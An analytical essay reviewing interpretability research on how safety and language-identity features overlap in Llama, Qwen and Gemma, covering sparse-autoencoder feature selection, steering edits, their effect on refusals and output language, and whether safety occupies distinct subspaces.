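A model's late layers determine both whether it refuses and which language it writes in. If these layers use the same directions for both, erasing language identity could weaken refusals, and strengthening refusals could change the language of the answer. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured how much these directions overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They then altered the safety directions during generation and recorded the effect on the output language. They tested English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, so their results don't cover languages as weakly supported as Yoruba or Zulu.

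### Splitting a vector into features

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than their vectors have entries, so each entry helps to represent several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a residual stream vector *x* into a longer list of numbers *h*, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

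ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training brings *x̂* close to *x* while keeping nearly all of *h* at zero. Each number in *h* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of the matrix *D* is the direction this feature adds to the vector. For Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained one autoencoder per layer, each with about 115,000 features, of which roughly 64 are active at a time.

To find the features related to safety, they gave each model 7,745 ethically doubtful questions about technology, translated into every language. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was harmful. For each feature, the team then computed the mutual information between its strength *s* at the last prompt token and the verdict *y*:

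MI = Σ *p*(*s*, *y*) log [*p*(*s*, *y*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*y*))]

This measures how much one can tell about the verdict from the feature's strength. Suppose half the answers are harmful. A feature that is active before 80% of the harmful answers and 20% of the others provides 0.28 bits of information about the verdict, out of a maximum of 1, while a feature that is active equally often before both provides none. For each language and layer, the team selected the five most informative features that were stronger before harmful answers as "harm features", and the five most informative that were stronger before safe answers as "harmless features". It chose five language features in the same way, replacing the verdict with whether the prompt was in that language.

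A harm feature in this sense predicts a harmful answer, whereas the harmfulness direction marks a harmful prompt.

Other experiments confirm that language features affect what a model writes. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that switching off a language's top two features makes a model much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affects other languages. *LangFIR* (2026) found the same in Llama-3.1-8B, with larger effects in later layers. Switching off the English features, however, made almost no difference.

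It is less certain that such features correspond to real units inside the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features and tested whether autoencoders could recover them. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder designs, including the one Upadhyaya and Sikdar used for Llama and Qwen, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On real models, autoencoders with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. A feature can still predict harmful answers without being a real unit of the model, but measured overlaps between features may depend on the particular autoencoder.

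### How much safety and language features overlap

Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the safety and language features in two ways. Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either set. Two sets of five with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11. Decoder cosine measures how similar the features' directions are. It takes each safety feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features, then averages the five results. A high cosine with little Jaccard overlap means the two sets contain different features that add similar directions to the vector. Random directions in vectors of this size would score about 0.02.

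In Llama and Qwen, the decoder cosine between harm features and language features was highest in the last third of the layers, averaging 0.30 and 0.34. Nearly all the harm features were also most informative there. Hindi in Qwen had the highest late-layer cosine, 0.57, although its Jaccard overlap was only 0.09. In Gemma, the harm features were also most informative in the last third, but they overlapped less with the language features there than in earlier layers. Six of the eight languages had no shared features, and the cosines were between 0.08 and 0.13.

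The overlap is partial even at its highest. A cosine of 0.30 means 9% of a direction's squared length lies along the other direction, and a cosine of 0.57 means 32%. Erasing a single language feature would therefore leave most of a typical harm feature intact, though erasing a whole language subspace could remove more.

The contrast with Gemma may be partly due to the autoencoders. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen, on chats and general text. For Gemma, they used published ones that had a different design and only 16,384 features per layer, and that were trained on Gemma before instruction tuning. Training the same kind of autoencoder on all three models would show how much of the difference remains.

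Some of the overlap could also have come from the judging, because the judges were told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. A feature that only helps a model write coherent Hindi would then predict harmful answers and could qualify as a harm feature, since an answer had to be coherent to be judged harmful.

Surprisingly, English had the least overlap in safety features with the other languages in the late layers of all three models, even though the refusal direction taken from English works in many languages. This may be because different small features add up to a similar overall direction. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen learned mainly from English text, so they may have split English concepts more finely than those of other languages.

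### Changing safety features while the model writes

To test whether overlap matters, Upadhyaya and Sikdar edited features at one layer while the model generated the first 100 tokens of its answer. They encoded each vector, changed the chosen features, and replaced the vector with the decoder's output. They then identified the language of each line of the answer.

The researchers switched off the five harm features in Hindi and strengthened the harmless features in German. In Vietnamese, they switched off the harmless features and replaced the harm features with Chinese ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after each edit, the change in the share of lines in the expected language, and the share of edited answers the judges rated highly fluent. For Hindi, the paper describes the language change in words and a chart.

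| Edit and model | Layer | Harmful answers (%) | Lines in expected language (points) | Highly fluent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama | 26 | 27.2 → 8.2 | large drop | 76 |
| Hindi, Qwen | 21 | 50.9 → 19.6 | large drop | 79 |
| Hindi, Gemma | 39 | 10.9 → 7.5 | little change | 95 |
| German, Llama | 18 | 28.3 → 16.2 | −5.7 | 92 |
| Vietnamese to Chinese, Llama | 19 | 26.5 → 20.1 | −0.4 | 98 |
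| Vietnamese to Chinese, Gemma | 19 | 9.7 → 7.9 | −5.1 | 90 |
| Vietnamese to Chinese, Qwen | 19 | 19.6 → 15.6 | −61.3 | 64 |

The Hindi results are consistent with the measured overlap between harm and language features, whose decoder cosine was 0.52 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma. But the edit also had less effect on safety in Gemma, where it prevented about 31% of the harmful answers, compared with 70% in Llama and 61% in Qwen. A weaker edit would disturb the output language less, regardless of the overlap.

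The judges counted garbled text as safe, which may account for some of the apparent safety gain. Harmful Hindi answers fell by 19 points in Llama, but 24% of the edited answers were less than highly fluent.

The German edit is better evidence that a model can refuse more often without changing its language. In a published example, Llama gives advice on stealing login cookies before the edit and declines in German after it. The safety and language features had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 at that layer.

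In the Vietnamese experiment, the cosine between the Vietnamese and Chinese safety features was 0.03 in Llama, 0.22 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen, and disruption to the output language increased in the same order. In Qwen, the Chinese harm features also had a cosine of 0.47 with the features that mark Chinese, so adding them at a strength of 10 would add about 4.7 along the nearest Chinese language direction. In one example, Qwen refuses in Chinese to answer a Vietnamese question about disguising packages.

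Upadhyaya and Sikdar propose using decoder cosine to predict how much a safety edit will shift the output language. Their results support this only as a rough guide. When they switched off Llama's harm features on MultiJail prompts, Vietnamese had a higher cosine than Chinese (0.47 against 0.41) but a smaller language shift (0.195 against 0.225). The experiments also differed in model, layer and type of edit, any of which could affect the size of the shift.

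A larger study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), found that similarity between steering directions is a poor predictor of side effects in general. It steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It also can't distinguish the effect of behaviour A on B from that of B on A, and these effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs with clear effects both ways. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Output language might be easier to predict, because a feature that points towards Chinese directly adds to the signal for Chinese.

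### Safety features chosen to avoid language

An experiment in the appendix comes closest to testing whether safety still works without language identity. Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the Vietnamese-to-Chinese swap at layer 19 of Qwen, the model whose output language had shifted most. This time they chose five Vietnamese harmless features and five Chinese harm features that were nearly perpendicular to the language features. They also excluded any Chinese harm features that were among the Vietnamese ones.

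| Measure | Original features | Nearly perpendicular features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Vietnamese harmless features and Vietnamese | 0.451 | 0.029 |
| Cosine, Chinese harm features and Chinese | 0.466 | 0.038 |
| Harmful answers (%) | 19.64 → 15.64 | 19.64 → 17.21 |
| Relative reduction in harmful answers (%) | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Change in lines in the expected language (points) | −61.3 | about 1 |

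The perpendicular features kept about 61% of the safety gain and avoided nearly all of the language shift. This is a better trade than weakening the original edit would give if its benefits and side effects shrank in proportion. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a comparison of steering methods, reports that effectiveness and side effects generally rise together as steering gets stronger. One way to test whether the advantage lasts would be to strengthen the perpendicular features until they prevent as many harmful answers as the original ones.

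The lost 39% doesn't necessarily measure how much safety depends on language. The team selected the new features for their low cosine with language, so they may also have been less informative about harmful answers. A cleaner test would keep the original features and subtract only the language component from each one. For a feature with a cosine of 0.45 to its nearest language feature, this would leave 89% of its length. If the safety gain remained, the weaker result would be due to the choice of features rather than the removal of language.

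It is also unclear why the swap made answers safer. Switching off features that predict safe answers should, if anything, increase harmful ones, and the inserted Chinese features also predict harmful answers. The gain may come from removing the Vietnamese harm features, or from disrupting the model. After the original swap, 36% of answers were less than highly fluent, and the judges would have counted any incoherent ones as safe. The paper gives no fluency figure for the perpendicular version, so its gain may be smaller partly because it broke fewer answers.

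The difference in safety is small in absolute terms. On the 1,500 questions reserved for these experiments, the original swap prevented about 60 harmful answers and the perpendicular one about 36. If the two runs had used separate random samples, chance could easily have produced a difference of 24 answers. Both runs used the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar report no confidence intervals.

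The starting figure of 19.64%, Qwen's rate for Vietnamese before the swap, also needs checking because the paper gives the same rate for Hindi after the harm features were switched off. The paper also gives 26.45% as Llama's starting rate for Vietnamese on two sets of questions. These repeats may be coincidences or copying errors. An error in the 19.64% would change both relative reductions, but not the 1.57-point gap between the final rates.

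Each edit changed only a few features at one layer, and layer 19 is not where Qwen's safety features are most informative. The experiments also lack a control that edits random features and one that rebuilds the vectors without changing any features. The rebuilding control matters because the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen leave roughly 13% to 24% of the variance unexplained, so rebuilding a vector changes it even when every feature stays the same. Since the parameters never changed, the result can't show what a model would learn if safety training could use only directions free of language.

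### Whether safety has directions of its own

Changing a safety direction that doesn't affect language may still affect other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ICLR 2026).

The researchers compared each model's parameters before and after alignment training and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, keeping only the part of each parameter change that lay in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this should preserve much more of the effect of the harmful training than of the mathematics training.

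In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it preserved both. Using the top quarter of the directions raised the mathematics score from 47% to 53%, while a random quarter raised it to 50%. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.55 to 1.80 with the top quarter and to 1.66 with a random quarter. The top directions made each kind of training more effective, which suggests that they matter for learning in general.

The pattern was less even in Llama-2-7B. Harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 2.34 with the top quarter of directions and to 1.91 with a random quarter. The mathematics score rose from 20% to 24% with the top quarter and to 23% with a random quarter. In that model, the main directions favoured harmful training more than the general conclusion implies.

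The team also fine-tuned models on a mixture in which one example in five was harmful. Removing the subspace from the resulting parameter change reduced both harmfulness and the mathematics score, so a developer could not use this subspace to filter out only the harm.

In the models' activations, mathematics problems and harmful prompts varied along overlapping sets of directions. Two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. This is compatible with the success of linear probes for harm. If harmful prompts lie at +2 on an axis and harmless ones at −2, both groups occupy the same one-dimensional subspace, yet a threshold at 0 separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that such a direction belongs to a stable subspace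 used only for safety.

This result is a more serious problem for methods that train or edit a small set of safety neurons than for erasing language identity, because those methods depend more on isolating safety. Erasure requires a developer to remove language without removing safety, so it can succeed even if safety shares directions with mathematics.

The choice of prompts affects which neurons those methods find. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used ten sets of harmful prompts to locate safety neurons in Llama-3-8B. Of the neurons found with any set, 58% were found with all ten. Excluding neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests lowered the figure to 19%. Agreement across ten sets is a strict test, so even 19% suggests a common core, but much of what looked like a stable safety region also served general ability.

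Safety training can still work through a small number of directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example points in nearly the same direction as the average gradient over many examples. A small subspace can therefore be effective for safety even if it also affects other behavior.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, selected sparse-autoencoder features whose strength differed between safe and unsafe answers. They used the directions of these features to initialise a small set of added parameters. The parameters' output initially lay along those directions, though training could then change the parameters.

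In Gemma-2-9B, 99.6% of answers were safe after this training, compared with 92.4% when the added parameters started from random values. The average score on general benchmarks was also higher, at 0.404 against 0.350. To extend the Vietnamese experiment to training, a developer could subtract the language component from the safety directions, initialise the added parameters with the result, train on English refusals, and test whether the model refuses harmful Vietnamese requests in Vietnamese.
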